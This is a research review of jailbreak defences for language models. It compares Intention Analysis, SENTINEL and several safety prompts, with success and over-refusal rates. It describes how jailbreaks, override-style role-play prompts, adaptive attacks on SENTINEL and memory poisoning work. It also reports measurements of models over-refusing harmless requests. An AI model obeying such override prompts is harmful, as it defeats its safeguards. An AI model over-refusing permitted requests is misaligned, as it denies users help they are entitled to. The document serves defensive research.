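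None of the five main attacks revised its prompts in response to a model running IA. Yeo and colleagues also tested PAIR, which does. IA reduced PAIR's success rate from 88% to 32% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 98% to 60% on GPT-4.1-mini and from 99% to 89% on Qwen-2.5-7B.

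## SENTINEL: inferring intent from what the model starts to write

Intention Analysis (IA) prompts a model to work out what the user wants while the whole jailbreak is still in its input. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) treats a prompt as a combination of a goal $G$ (the task the user wants done) and a framing $F$ (the way the prompt presents that task). A jailbreak keeps $G$ and changes $F$ until the model complies. IA is difficult because the model has to read $F$ to recover $G$.

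Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DoubtProbe* that a defence that judges the intention behind a prompt depends on the same process of interpretation that the attacker is trying to manipulate. Their tests suggest that having a separate model judge the intention is not enough. In SelfDefend-Intent, a second language model examines the user's intention while the first one answers. On Qwen2.5-72B, this defence cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 83% to 4% for prompts found by random search, but only from 42.8% to 37.4% for DAN role-play prompts. *Exploring the Vulnerability of the Content Moderation Guardrail in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that prompts written to disguise the user's intention can get past intention-analysis defences.

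Chen and colleagues give an example where the one-pass version of IA fails. The jailbreak tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions, play an unrestricted version of itself and explain how to steal enriched uranium. IA's safety instruction comes before this text, so the order to disregard earlier instructions also covers it, and the model complies with the jailbreak.

The SENTINEL defence infers the intention behind a prompt from the model's reply. An attacker can surround a harmful request with any amount of misleading text, but a successful jailbreak still has to make the model answer that request. The parts of the prompt that the answer addresses are therefore likely to contain the real request.

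### An earlier defence based on the answer

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) had already used the model's answer to infer intent in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*. Their defence lets the model write a complete reply, then prompts a language model to infer the request that would produce it. If there are several candidates, the defence chooses the most harmful. The original model then receives the inferred request. If it refuses, the user gets a refusal; otherwise, the user gets the first reply unchanged.

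The guess is usually a plain request without the jailbreak's wrapping, so a safety-trained model is more likely to refuse it. A bad guess could cause a harmless request to be refused, so the defence also computes how likely the model is to write the original reply in response to the guessed request, and ignores the guess if that likelihood is too low.

The team tested the method on 50 harmful requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Without a defence, the iterative attack PAIR succeeded against Vicuna-13B 92% of the time. Backtranslation reduced this to 6% when PAIR had prepared its prompts on the undefended model, but only to 44% when PAIR could try them against the defended model. An attacker has less control over the reply than over the prompt, but can still influence it.

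*Bidirectional Intention Inference Enhances* (2025) combines the two approaches by inferring intention from both the user's request and the model's response, for conversations in which the harmful purpose emerges over several turns.

SENTINEL compares hidden states before the reply is complete, whereas backtranslation needs the full reply and asks a model to guess the request in words.

### Matching the prompt to the reply

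SENTINEL cuts the prompt, and the part of the reply written so far, into overlapping windows of 5, 10 and 15 tokens, moving along one token at a time. For each window $w$, it averages the last-layer hidden states $h_t$ of the tokens and scales the result to length 1:

$$f_w = \frac{1}{|w|}\sum_{t\in w} h_t, \qquad \tilde{f}_w = \frac{f_w}{\lVert f_w\rVert}.$$

Windows with similar meanings should have vectors that lie close together. SENTINEL then gives each prompt window $i$ a weight $p_i$ and each reply window $j$ a weight $q_j$. The weights are never negative, and each set adds up to 1. SENTINEL looks for the weights that minimise

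$$p^{\top} D_{\mu\nu}\, q \;-\; \alpha\left(p^{\top} D_{\mu\mu}\, p + q^{\top} D_{\nu\nu}\, q\right).$$

The matrix $D_{\mu\nu}$ contains the squared distance $\lVert \tilde{f}_i - \tilde{f}_j\rVert^2$ between every prompt window and every reply window. $D_{\mu\mu}$ contains the squared distances between pairs of prompt windows, and $D_{\nu\nu}$ those between pairs of reply windows. The first term is small when the heavily weighted prompt windows resemble the heavily weighted reply windows. The terms in brackets are large when the heavily weighted windows within the prompt or within the reply differ from one another, and $\alpha$ determines how much this diversity counts.

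Without the diversity terms, the best solution could be a single pair of near-identical windows, and the rest of the request would drop out. Chen and colleagues add the terms to prevent this, but at their setting of $\alpha = 0.25$ they are only a partial remedy. Let $m_p$ and $m_q$ be the weighted averages of the prompt and reply vectors, and let $\mathrm{Var}_p$ and $\mathrm{Var}_q$ measure how far the vectors spread around those averages. Because the distances are squared, the objective equals

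$$(1-2\alpha)\left(\mathrm{Var}_p + \mathrm{Var}_q\right) + \lVert m_p - m_q\rVert^2.$$

With $\alpha = 0.25$, the factor in front of the variances is 0.5, so spreading the weight is still penalised, but only half as much as without the diversity terms. SENTINEL also starts from equal weights and takes only five optimisation steps, which probably helps keep the weight from collapsing onto one pair.

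Next, SENTINEL gives each token $t$ in the prompt and the reply a score $s_t$, the average normalised weight of all the windows that contain the token. For each of five thresholds between 0 and 1, it then keeps only the tokens that score at or above the threshold. This produces five versions of the combined text, from nearly complete to heavily cut.

SENTINEL keeps two of the five versions. It starts with the one that has the highest total score and adds the one least similar to it. Since scores are never negative, the least filtered version always has the highest total. The pair is therefore usually a version close to the full text and a much shorter extract.

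To judge whether a version $z$ is harmful, SENTINEL runs it through the model and takes the hidden state $h(z)$ at the layer and token position for which it has computed the refusal direction. With $\hat{r}$ for that direction scaled to length 1, the harmfulness score is the projection

$$s_{\text{refusal}}(z) = \langle h(z), \hat{r}\rangle.$$

If the average score of the two versions exceeds a threshold $\tau$, SENTINEL stops the reply and appends a refusal. Chen and colleagues set $\tau$ two standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, so about 97.5% of them should fall below it. The check runs every ten tokens for the first hundred tokens of the reply.

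### A small example

Suppose a user asks for a tale of dragons and then for a way to break into a neighbour's house, and the model begins to explain the break-in. To keep the arithmetic short, take three prompt windows ("a tale of dragons", "how to break into", "a neighbour's house") and two reply windows ("to break into", "the neighbour's house"). Let the squared distance be 0 between matching windows, 1 between the two halves of the request, and 2 between the story and anything else. Then

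$$D_{\mu\nu} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2\\ 0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With equal weights on all windows and $\alpha = 0.25$, the objective is about 0.60. Moving the story's weight to the two request windows lowers it to 0.25. The optimiser moves this way because the story resembles nothing in the reply, and it gives the two halves of the request equal weight because their distances are symmetrical. Putting all the weight on one matching pair would lower the objective to 0, but the optimiser does not move towards that solution from equal weights.

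The words of the request now score high, and the words about dragons score near zero. Suppose harmless texts have an average projection of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which makes $\tau = 3$. If the full text scores 2.4, it passes on its own. If the extract about breaking into a house scores 4.2, the average of the two scores is 3.3, which is above $\tau$, so SENTINEL stops the reply.

Real prompts give messier results. In an AutoDAN example from Chen and colleagues, a long role-play text ends with a request for a script that damages a hard drive. The words "hard" and "drive" in that request score 0.71 and 0.63, well above most of the role-play. But the highest score, 1.00, goes to the word "how" in an opening phrase that the jailbreak includes for the model to use. The reply copies this phrase, so the matching step detects it. SENTINEL finds whatever parts of the prompt the reply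 repeats, which usually include the request but can include other text too.

Chen and colleagues tested whether finding the request matters by replacing the matching scores with random ones, a control that the original study of IA lacks. They measured how often a token from the original request outranked a token from the wrapping. With matching, the rate was close to 1 on GCG and AutoDAN prompts. On GPTFuzzer prompts, it was about 0.9 with Llama2-7B and 0.75 with Vicuna-7B. With random scores, it stayed near the 0.5 expected by chance, and the resulting extracts often made jailbreaks look harmless. The model was more likely to refuse a request when the extract captured it better.

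### SENTINEL compared with Intention Analysis

Chen and colleagues also tested both versions of IA on two newer models, with 300 prompts per attack. FewShot is a fairly simple form of prompt rewriting, and RADICAL mixes harmful instructions with harmless ones. ASR in per cent was:

| Model | Defence | GCG | FewShot | PAIR | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | RADICAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | One-pass IA | 4.67 | 3.67 | 19.67 | 18.33 | 15.33 | 12.67 |
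| Llama3.1-8B | Two-pass IA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 9.33 | 8.67 | 10.33 |
| Llama3.1-8B | SENTINEL | 2.33 | 2.33 | 3.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 6.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | One-pass IA | 7.33 | 7.67 | 20.33 | 21.67 | 24.33 | 18.00 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Two-pass IA | 2.67 | 2.00 | 9.67 | 12.00 | 13.00 | 13.33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | SENTINEL | 3.00 | 3.33 | 5.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 8.67 |

SENTINEL has a clear lead against AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, the two attacks with the longest prompts. On Llama3.1-8B, 28 of the 300 AutoDAN prompts got past two-pass IA and one got past SENTINEL. This supports the objection to IA, since long role-play texts give an attacker the most room to interfere with the analysis.

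Two-pass IA did better on GCG and FewShot, but only by one to four prompts in 300, which could be chance. These prompts are short, averaging 45 tokens for GCG and 74 for FewShot, against 1,478 for AutoDAN. They contain little framing to mislead the model, so asking it directly about the intent works about as well as matching hidden states.

The 5% figure for PAIR against two-pass IA on Llama3.1-8B should be treated with some caution. Yeo and colleagues recorded 32% on the same model when PAIR could revise its prompts in response to the defence. The two teams' different judges may explain some of the gap, but it could also arise if Chen and colleagues used prompts prepared in advance. The comparison also omits undefended results and IA's over-refusal rates, so it doesn't show which defence offers the better trade-off.

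#### Harmful text in the first reply

With two-pass IA, a model can produce harmful text in stage 1 even when it refuses in stage 2. In the earlier example of anti-vaccination propaganda, the model named the intention in stage 1 as asked, but then followed the jailbreak's instruction to speak as an unrestricted model.

If the application hides stage 1, the user sees only the refusal and the attack has failed. The stage 1 text leaks if the application streams both replies to the screen, returns the whole conversation to a developer's program, or keeps it in a log that others can read. Chen and colleagues do not say which reply their judge read, so some of the successes recorded against two-pass IA may be such leaks.

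SENTINEL can also release some harmful text, because it checks the reply while the model is writing it. An application that streams every token would show at least the first ten before the first check. It could prevent this by holding back each block of ten tokens until the block passes, which would add a short delay.

### More refusals, slightly lower accuracy

The main tests of SENTINEL used four older models. The table gives rates in per cent, first without SENTINEL and then with it. The ordinary requests are 2,000 harmless queries from three general collections, and the OR-Bench requests are 2,000 harmless questions that look harmful.

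| Model | ASR, AutoDAN | ASR, PAIR | Refusals, ordinary requests | Refusals, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.00 → 0.00 | 26.00 → 2.33 | 0.93 → 3.05 | 15.76 → 34.02 |
| Llama3-8B | 3.67 → 0.67 | 18.33 → 1.66 | 0.77 → 3.09 | 7.44 → 29.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.33 → 0.67 | 67.00 → 2.00 | 0.53 → 1.59 | 1.73 → 24.66 |
| Vicuna-7B | 84.67 → 2.67 | 67.33 → 7.33 | 0.53 → 2.05 | 5.34 → 20.76 |

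Chen and colleagues describe SENTINEL's over-refusal as low. This is fair for ordinary requests but not for the borderline questions in OR-Bench, where SENTINEL quadruples Llama3-8B's refusal rate. The fine-tuned models in the same comparison refused even more of these questions.

The last step is probably the cause. Matching removes irrelevant wrapping, but a harmless question about a dangerous subject has none. The decision then depends on the refusal direction, along which such questions already lie close to harmful ones.

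Accuracy on exam questions fell slightly. On Llama3-8B, it fell from 68.69% to 66.37% on GSM8K (school mathematics) and from 60.75% to 58.54% on ARC-C (science questions). Each is a relative drop of about 3.5%, close to the 3.09% refusal rate on ordinary requests, so false alarms may account for most of the loss.

Matching and scoring took an average of 0.17 seconds for GCG prompts and 0.43 seconds for AutoDAN prompts on one A100 graphics processor. Chen and colleagues estimate that this adds less than 10% to normal generation time. Harmless requests will usually need more checks than these attacks, because SENTINEL stops at the first alarm and a harmless reply should never raise one. SENTINEL needs access to the model's hidden states, so a developer who uses a closed model through an API can't add it.

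### The designers' own adaptive attack

An attacker who knows how SENTINEL works might try to make it extract the wrong words. Chen and colleagues simulated this on Vicuna-7B with full access to the model's internals. They added 20 adjustable vectors to the input, in the place where a GCG suffix would go, and trained them to minimise

$$L = L_{\text{beh}} + L_{\text{adv}}.$$

$L_{\text{beh}}$ is low when the model is likely to produce a chosen compliant opening. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the average of $\sigma(s_i - s_j)$ over every pair of a token $i$ that states the harmful request and an irrelevant token $j$, where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the tokens' SENTINEL scores. The function $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 as its input increases, so $L_{\text{adv}}$ is low when the irrelevant tokens score higher than the tokens that state the request.

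The team tried two versions of $L_{\text{beh}}$. One rewards only a generic compliant opening, which gives SENTINEL little to match. The other also rewards naming the harmful behaviour immediately after that opening. The table gives the ASR (%) of both versions and of the ordinary attacks on Vicuna-7B with SENTINEL running.

| Attack | Ordinary version | Adaptive, generic opening | Adaptive, opening names the harm |
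|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 6.00 | 3.00 | 4.33 |
| AutoDAN | 2.67 | 6.67 | 5.33 |
| GPTFuzzer | 4.33 | 3.67 | 4.67 |

With the generic opening, the attack disrupted the extraction, and tokens from the request outranked irrelevant ones only 14% to 32% of the time. But the replies often drifted off the subject or turned into gibberish, so few were harmful. When the attack kept the reply on the subject, tokens from the request outranked irrelevant ones at least 95% of the time. This is good evidence for SENTINEL's central idea, that a useful harmful answer tends to reveal the request.

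This result is much weaker evidence that the defence would hold against a determined attacker. The adaptive version of GCG did worse than the ordinary one, even though an attacker who knows about SENTINEL can still use the ordinary prompts, so the optimisation did not find the best available attack. The loss function also has no term for the projection on the refusal direction, which SENTINEL uses to make its final decision. An attacker could try to lower that projection without interfering with the extraction.

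The test also did not cover replies that become harmful only after the first hundred tokens, when the checks have ended. A defence's designers choose which weaknesses to attack and when to stop, and they have little incentive to keep searching once the results look good. The jump from 6% to 44% when PAIR could respond to backtranslation shows how much the choice of attack can matter for a defence of this type.

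### Other ways to isolate the intention

Several other defences from 2026 also analyse intent outside the conversation under attack, although most still have to read the jailbreak.

Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Perspective for Enhancing Jailbreak Attack and Defense*, fine-tuned a separate model, Qwen2.5-7B, to extract a prompt's intention. They trained it on complicated prompts paired with plain statements of their intentions. The model also receives a graph of prompt features, such as role-play or the number of steps requested, with links showing which features appear to cause harmful replies. It passes its statement of the intention to whatever safety mechanism comes next.

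The extracted intentions matched the reference versions only loosely. Their average ROUGE score (overlap in wording, from 0 to 100) was 21.7 with the graph and 16.2 without it. Still, with the extractor in place, strengthened versions of the team's attacks succeeded only 5% of the time on the team's own prompts and 0.13% on StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests. A rough statement of the intention may be enough to trigger a refusal. The training data came from 100 jailbreak templates. The team leaves optimised attacks such as GCG to future work.

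*InDe-LLM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) works on hidden states instead of words. According to the paper, disguising a harmful request moves it towards harmless requests along the direction that controls refusal. The defence applies a projection that separates out the harmful intention while leaving harmless inputs largely unaffected, then steers the model towards refusing. Wang, Zhang and colleagues report that it improves on other defences by 27.2% to 43.5% across three models and ten attacks. Like SENTINEL, it requires access to the model's internals.

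*Capability-Routed Guard* (Liu, Wu and Sakuma, 2026) describes a defence for closed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the prompt first and separates the task the user wants done from the surrounding instructions, roles and supposed reasoning steps. It also rates the risk from 0 to 5, and the guard blocks high-risk requests. For other requests, the guard removes the suspicious context before the main model sees it, and in doubtful cases it also limits how long the main model can reason. A further check then compares the main model's answer with the extracted task.

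The attacks in this test disguise harmful goals as steps in a reasoning problem. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, an attack called CoT-Hijacking succeeded every time without a defence and 12% of the time with the guard. IntentionReasoner, an earlier defence that analyses the user's intention and rewrites risky prompts, let 55% of these attacks through. SEAL, an attack that uses layers of ciphers, succeeded 4% of the time with the guard and 94% with IntentionReasoner. The guard raised the over-refusal rate on XSTest only slightly for Gemini, from 11.4% to 12.0%, but raised it from 4.8% to 8.8% for ChatGPT o4-mini.

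Much of this protection comes from the final check of the answer. Without it, the ASR of CoT-Hijacking rose from 12% to 26%. The quality of the extractor made more difference to harmless users than to attackers. Replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered the ASR only to 9%, but cut over-refusal to 3.2%. This over-refusal rate is lower than without any defence, because the guard can answer a harmless question itself when the main model refuses.

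Liu and colleagues also tested a version of CoT-Hijacking with full access to the guard's instructions. More of the attack prompts got past the first stage, but the final check caught the additional harmful answers and the ASR stayed the same. The team acknowledges that this does not show that the defence is secure against every adaptive attack.

DoubtProbe, a defence proposed by Yin and colleagues, tries not to depend on reading the intention correctly. One model writes a structured summary of the prompt, another reconstructs the prompt from the summary alone, and a third compares the reconstruction with the original. If a jailbreak has scattered or disguised its request, parts of the request may be missing from the reconstruction, and the defence flags the mismatch. A separate check looks for openly harmful requests.

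For attacks that hide a request inside computer code, SENTINEL lowered the success rate from 15.2% to 0.1%. DAN prompts, which are fluent and survive summarising, still succeeded 24.9% of the time. When attacks could adapt to the defence, PAIR succeeded 10% of the time and a version of AutoDAN 22%.

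## Safety prompts compared on current models

SENTINEL needs access to a model's hidden states, and most of the other defences that isolate the intention need a second model. IA needs only a prompt, so the closest comparison is with other safety prompts. In the original study, IA's advantage over these came mostly from models with weak safety training. Newer models refuse more harmful requests without a safety prompt, so adding one can prevent fewer harmful responses.

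### The form of each prompt

Self-Reminder, from 2023, is a plain safety instruction. It tells the model that it should answer the user's query responsibly and "should not generate harmful or misleading content". A shorter reminder follows the query.

Researchers place these sentences differently. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) puts one directly before the query and the other directly after it. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) puts the opening in the system prompt and the closing reminder at the end of the user's message. The IA study used only the system prompt, so results published as Self-Reminder do not all come from the same prompt.

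In-context defence (ICD) shows the model how to refuse. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, put $k$ finished exchanges in front of the user's message $x$:

$$[x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x].$$

Each $x_i$ is a harmful request and each $y_i$ is a refusal. The prompt usually includes one or two examples, which don't have to be about the same subject as the user's message.

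The team explains the effect by treating the model as a mixture of a harmful and a safe way of responding, $P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda) P_S$. A refusal is at least $e^{\Delta}$ times as likely under $P_S$ as under $P_H$, so each refusal in the conversation shifts the balance towards $P_S$. To bring the expected harmfulness of the next reply, on a scale from 0 to 1, within $\epsilon$ of the purely safe level, it is enough to have

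$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}\right).$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, $\Delta = 2$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 1.9, so two examples suffice.

This result is for a plain harmful request. An attacker can make the model more likely to comply by filling the prompt with examples of a model answering harmful requests, which Wei and colleagues call an in-context attack (ICA). On Vicuna-7B, an attack with ten such examples succeeded 87% of the time without a defence and 56% of the time with two example refusals added. A long role-play jailbreak might overcome the example refusals in a similar way.

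Goal prioritisation is a prompt that tells the model to "always prioritize safety goal over helpfulness goal". Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) present it in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization*, where they object that Self-Reminder stresses safety without telling the model what to do when safety and helpfulness conflict. Their prompt includes two worked examples: a question about getting good grades, which is answered in full, and a dangerous request, which is refused. For the real query, the model must write a short section of "internal thoughts" on whether answering would break the rule before it gives its final response. An application can hide the thoughts. Llama models had trouble with this prompt, so the team wrote them a variant that also warns against being too conservative.

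Robust prompt optimisation (RPO) leaves the wording to a search algorithm. It works like GCG in reverse, looking for a suffix that makes the model refuse. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024), in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, choose the suffix $p$ that solves

$$\min_p \; -\log P(\text{refusal} \mid \tilde{x} \oplus p), \qquad \tilde{x} = \arg\min_{x' \in \mathcal{A}(x)} -\log P(\text{compliance} \mid x' \oplus p).$$

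Here $\mathcal{A}(x)$ is the set of jailbroken versions of the request $x$, and $\tilde{x}$ is the version that works best against the current suffix. The search used 25 harmful requests and three kinds of attack: GCG, PAIR and hand-written jailbreaks. It reselected the most effective attack every 50 steps and, in between, swapped tokens in the suffix to make refusal more likely. After 500 steps on Llama-2-7B, it produced a 20-token suffix, which the developer adds after the user's message.

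The suffix also worked on other models, though unevenly. On GPT-4, it cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench, but only from 33.8% to 31.2% on HarmBench, whose requests are more varied.

### What Intention Analysis adds

These prompts overlap, since goal prioritisation combines a safety instruction, an example refusal and a short analysis in one reply. IA has no examples or explicit ranking of goals. It has the model identify what the user wants, whereas goal prioritisation has the model check whether an answer would break a rule. In IA, the model also writes its analysis in a separate reply and then receives a new instruction, which comes after the jailbreak.

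No experiment isolates these differences, but Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested how much a written analysis contributes to their own prompt, goal prioritisation. On ChatGPT, the average ASR was 66.4% without a defence, 28.1% with Self-Reminder and 3.6% with goal prioritisation. With goal prioritisation but without the written analysis, called "internal thoughts", the ASR was 10.5%. The rule and the examples therefore provided most of the protection, and the analysis lowered the ASR by about another seven percentage points.

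The analysis helped most against disguises a reader can see through. Removing it raised the ASR of single-character role-play from 2.5% to 25.0%, but lowered that of optimised suffixes from 5.0% to 1.2%. The version without thoughts also used a different example of a harmful request, so these changes may not be due entirely to the analysis. Still, the comparison supports the idea behind IA that a model benefits from analysing a disguised request before answering.

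### The trade-off on plain requests

In September 2026, Mia and colleagues published the most useful comparison on newer models. They tested 16 defences, including IA and the four other safety prompts, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-4B, using the same software and the same judge, GPT-5-mini. Both models are small and much weaker than the strongest models of 2026.

In the first test, the models answered XSTest's 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts without a jailbreak. The judge counted an attack as successful if the reply gave meaningful help with a harmful request. It counted full and partial refusals of harmless requests as over-refusals. The table gives both rates in per cent.

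| Defence | ASR, Llama | Over-refusal, Llama | ASR, Qwen | Over-refusal, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.51 | 8.0 | 3.67 | 2.4 |
| Self-Reminder | 2.01 | 22.0 | 1.01 | 4.8 |
| ICD | 2.01 | 7.2 | 0.53 | 7.6 |
| Goal prioritisation | 0.00 | 17.6 | 2.69 | 7.2 |
| RPO | 6.50 | 57.2 | 4.00 | 16.0 |
| IA | 0.50 | 32.4 | 2.59 | 23.2 |

The ASR columns cover only the harmful prompts, and the over-refusal columns only the harmless ones. The ASR of 2.51% matches 5 prompts out of 199 but no whole number out of 200, so one reply apparently went unscored. Mia and colleagues' reported accuracy of 94.43% for the undefended Llama model confirms this, since it matches 194 harmful and 230 harmless prompts handled correctly out of 449.

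On Llama, IA reduced harmful answers from five to one and raised refusals of harmless requests from 20 to 81. That is about 15 additional refusals for each harmful answer prevented. The drop in harmful answers could be chance, but the rise in refusals is far too large for that.

Goal prioritisation prevented all five harmful answers and added 24 refusals, so it did at least as well as IA on both measures. ICD prevented one harmful answer and removed two refusals, which is practically no change. Self-Reminder also prevented one harmful answer but added 35 refusals. RPO made the model worse on both measures, with 13 harmful answers and 143 refusals.

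The ASRs for Qwen are harder to compare because more replies went unscored. The undefended rate is consistent with 7 harmful answers out of 191, and the rate for goal prioritisation with 5 out of 186, so the unscored replies outnumber the harmful ones. The over-refusal rates don't have this problem. IA refused 58 harmless requests on Qwen, compared with 6 for the undefended model and 12 for Self-Reminder. Self-Reminder's over-refusal rate evidently depends on the model, while IA's was high on both.

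### Why the gain shrinks but the cost remains

A defence can prevent only the harmful answers that a model would otherwise give. Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $A_0$ and $A_1$ the ASR without and with the defence, and $R_0$ and $R_1$ the corresponding over-refusal rates. For $N$ requests,

$$\text{harmful answers prevented} = N h (A_0 - A_1) \le N h A_0,$$

$$\text{extra refusals} = N (1-h)(R_1 - R_0).$$

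Better safety training lowers $A_0$, which reduces the maximum benefit of any safety prompt. The second expression doesn't contain $A_0$. The prompt accompanies every request, including the many that need no protection, and makes the model more likely to refuse borderline ones.

Suppose Llama with IA receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and plainly worded. At the XSTest rates, IA would prevent about two harmful answers, and no defence could prevent more than two or three. If the other 9,900 requests were all as borderline as XSTest's, IA would add about 2,400 refusals. Ordinary traffic contains far fewer borderline requests, so the actual increase would be much smaller.

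The gain against jailbreaks also declined between successive versions of GPT-4. Zhang, Yang and colleagues found that goal prioritisation reduced the ASR by 45 percentage points on the June 2023 version, from 48.3% to 3.1%. On the January 2024 version, which was safer to begin with, it reduced the ASR by 11 points, from 11.9% to 0.5%.

Mia and colleagues combined security, answer quality and speed into one score, and the undefended model ranked in the top three for both Llama and Qwen. They conclude that adding a defence does not necessarily improve the whole system. However, they calculated these scores from XSTest alone, so the ranking leaves out the resistance to jailbreaks that these defences are meant to provide.

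### Nine jailbreaks on Llama

For the jailbreak test, the team took 50 harmful requests from AdvBench and applied nine attacks to each, on Llama only. People also checked the judge's verdicts. Besides attacks already described, the set included TAP, which extends PAIR by exploring several lines of rewriting and dropping the weak ones. Cipher encodes the request, and CodeChameleon encrypts it inside a programming task. Jailbroken is a collection of simpler tricks, such as dictating the opening of the reply. ASR in per cent was:

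| Attack | None | Self-Reminder | ICD | Goal prioritisation | RPO | IA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 76 | 20 | 66 | 10 | 64 | 0 |
| PAIR | 22 | 6 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| TAP | 40 | 6 | 24 | 14 | 16 | 16 |
| GCG | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cipher | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepInception | 42 | 8 | 16 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| CodeChameleon | 62 | 18 | 46 | 4 | 0 | 16 |
| ICA | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
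| Jailbroken | 22 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Average | 34.0 | 6.4 | 20.2 | 6.2 | 10.0 | 4.2 |

A model that gave harmful answers to 2.5% of plain requests gave them to 34% of disguised ones. When a model is under attack, there are many more harmful answers for a safety prompt to prevent, so the case for using one is much stronger.

Counts make the choice between them clearer. There were 450 attack prompts, and the last column shows how many of the 250 harmless XSTest prompts were refused.

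| Defence | Successful jailbreaks (of 450) | Harmless requests refused (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 153 | 20 |
| ICD | 91 | 18 |
| RPO | 45 | 143 |
| Self-Reminder | 29 | 55 |
| Goal prioritisation | 28 | 44 |
| IA | 19 | 81 |

ICD stopped 62 jailbreaks without measurably increasing refusals. Goal prioritisation stopped 63 more jailbreaks than ICD, with 26 more refusals. IA stopped only nine more jailbreaks than goal prioritisation, with 37 more refusals. The difference of nine could be due to chance, so for most purposes goal prioritisation gives the better balance of safety and over-refusal on this model. An operator who expects long role-play attacks might still prefer IA, which let through none of the 50 AutoDAN prompts, compared with five for goal prioritisation and ten for Self-Reminder.

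IA did less well against TAP and CodeChameleon, each of which got past it eight times in 50. RPO and goal prioritisation both handled CodeChameleon better. ICD was weak against AutoDAN, which got past it 33 times. This fits the account that a long jailbreak outweighs the refusals, though the test doesn't establish that as the reason.

Some of these attacks were weak. Without a defence, GCG never succeeded and ICA succeeded only once, so neither is useful for testing the safety prompts. PAIR succeeded against the undefended model only a quarter as often as in the tests by Yeo and colleagues, so its 4% success rate against IA is probably too low. The 0% rate for AutoDAN prompts may also be too low, since some of those prompts got past IA when Chen and colleagues tested the same model. The comparison between defences is more reliable than the absolute rates.

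### Answer quality and waiting time

GPT-5-mini also scored the answers to the harmless XSTest prompts for relevance, quality and helpfulness. The table gives the average of the three scores, out of 100, and the total time per request in seconds.

| Defence | Quality, Llama | Quality, Qwen | Seconds, Llama | Seconds, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 76.4 | 13.6 | 72.4 |
| Self-Reminder | 75.3 | 81.6 | 14.7 | 67.4 |
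| ICD | 76.5 | 72.9 | 13.3 | 79.3 |
| Goal prioritisation | 63.2 | 69.6 | 14.3 | 70.6 |
| RPO | 52.7 | 64.3 | 149.7 | 194.1 |
| IA | 69.2 | 75.2 | 15.7 | 164.9 |

Goal prioritisation loses some of its advantage here. On Llama it refused far fewer harmless requests than IA, but its average quality score was six points lower, so the answers it did give must have been worse. Its original tests showed a similar decline on an older model, Llama2-7B-Chat, where the average answer to ordinary questions shrank from 464 to 222 tokens and the win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 88% to 74%.

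IA fully or partly refused 23% of the harmless requests on Qwen, yet its quality score fell by only about one point, so the judge evidently gave partial refusals considerable credit. Self-Reminder scored five points higher than no defence, possibly because the helpfulness score also rewards "appropriate" assistance and a judge may rate caution as appropriate.

IA's effect on waiting time depends on the model. On Llama, writing the final answer took 4.3 seconds without a defence and 6.4 with IA. The total wait on Llama also includes about nine seconds in which another model decides whether to use a tool. On Qwen, writing the final answer took 63 seconds without a defence and 155 with IA. Qwen reasons at length before it answers, and IA requires two replies. Qwen's increase is much larger than the 18% to 70% in the original IA study, and operators of other reasoning models could face the same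 problem.

RPO's results are hard to explain. Zhou and colleagues reported that the suffix did not cause unnecessary refusals, and 20 extra input tokens cannot by themselves make a request take ten times as long. Total tokens per request on Llama rose from 298 to 3,007. A suffix optimised on an older model may make Llama-3.1 give long, confused answers, or the tested implementation may do extra work for each request. Until someone explains the difference, these figures are weak evidence against RPO in general.

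### A safe answer can hide an unsafe plan

Besides answering, an AI agent may plan a task, call tools such as a search engine, and save notes that it reads again later. Mia and colleagues therefore also examined these intermediate steps, using harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark and Llama as the answering model. The published rates are consistent with a set of 52 tasks.

The test used three attacks. AgenticRed automatically evolves jailbreak prompts. MINJA plants harmful material in an agent's memory through ordinary-looking queries, so that the agent retrieves it later. TRACE breaks a harmful task into steps and revises its approach using feedback. The only safety prompts tested were Self-Reminder and ICD. The table also includes Self-Eval, a defence in which a model assesses whether content is harmful. Rates are percentages.

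| Attack and outcome | No defence | Self-Reminder | ICD | Self-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenticRed: harmful final answers | 25.0 | 19.2 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| AgenticRed: unsafe plans | 35.1 | 35.9 | 30.2 | 26.1 |
| MINJA: harmful final answers | 17.3 | 5.8 | 13.5 | 0.0 |
| MINJA: unsafe memory | 93.2 | 93.6 | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| TRACE: harmful final answers | 11.5 | 11.5 | 15.4 | 0.0 |
| TRACE: unsafe plans | 91.5 | 89.4 | 93.3 | 93.6 |

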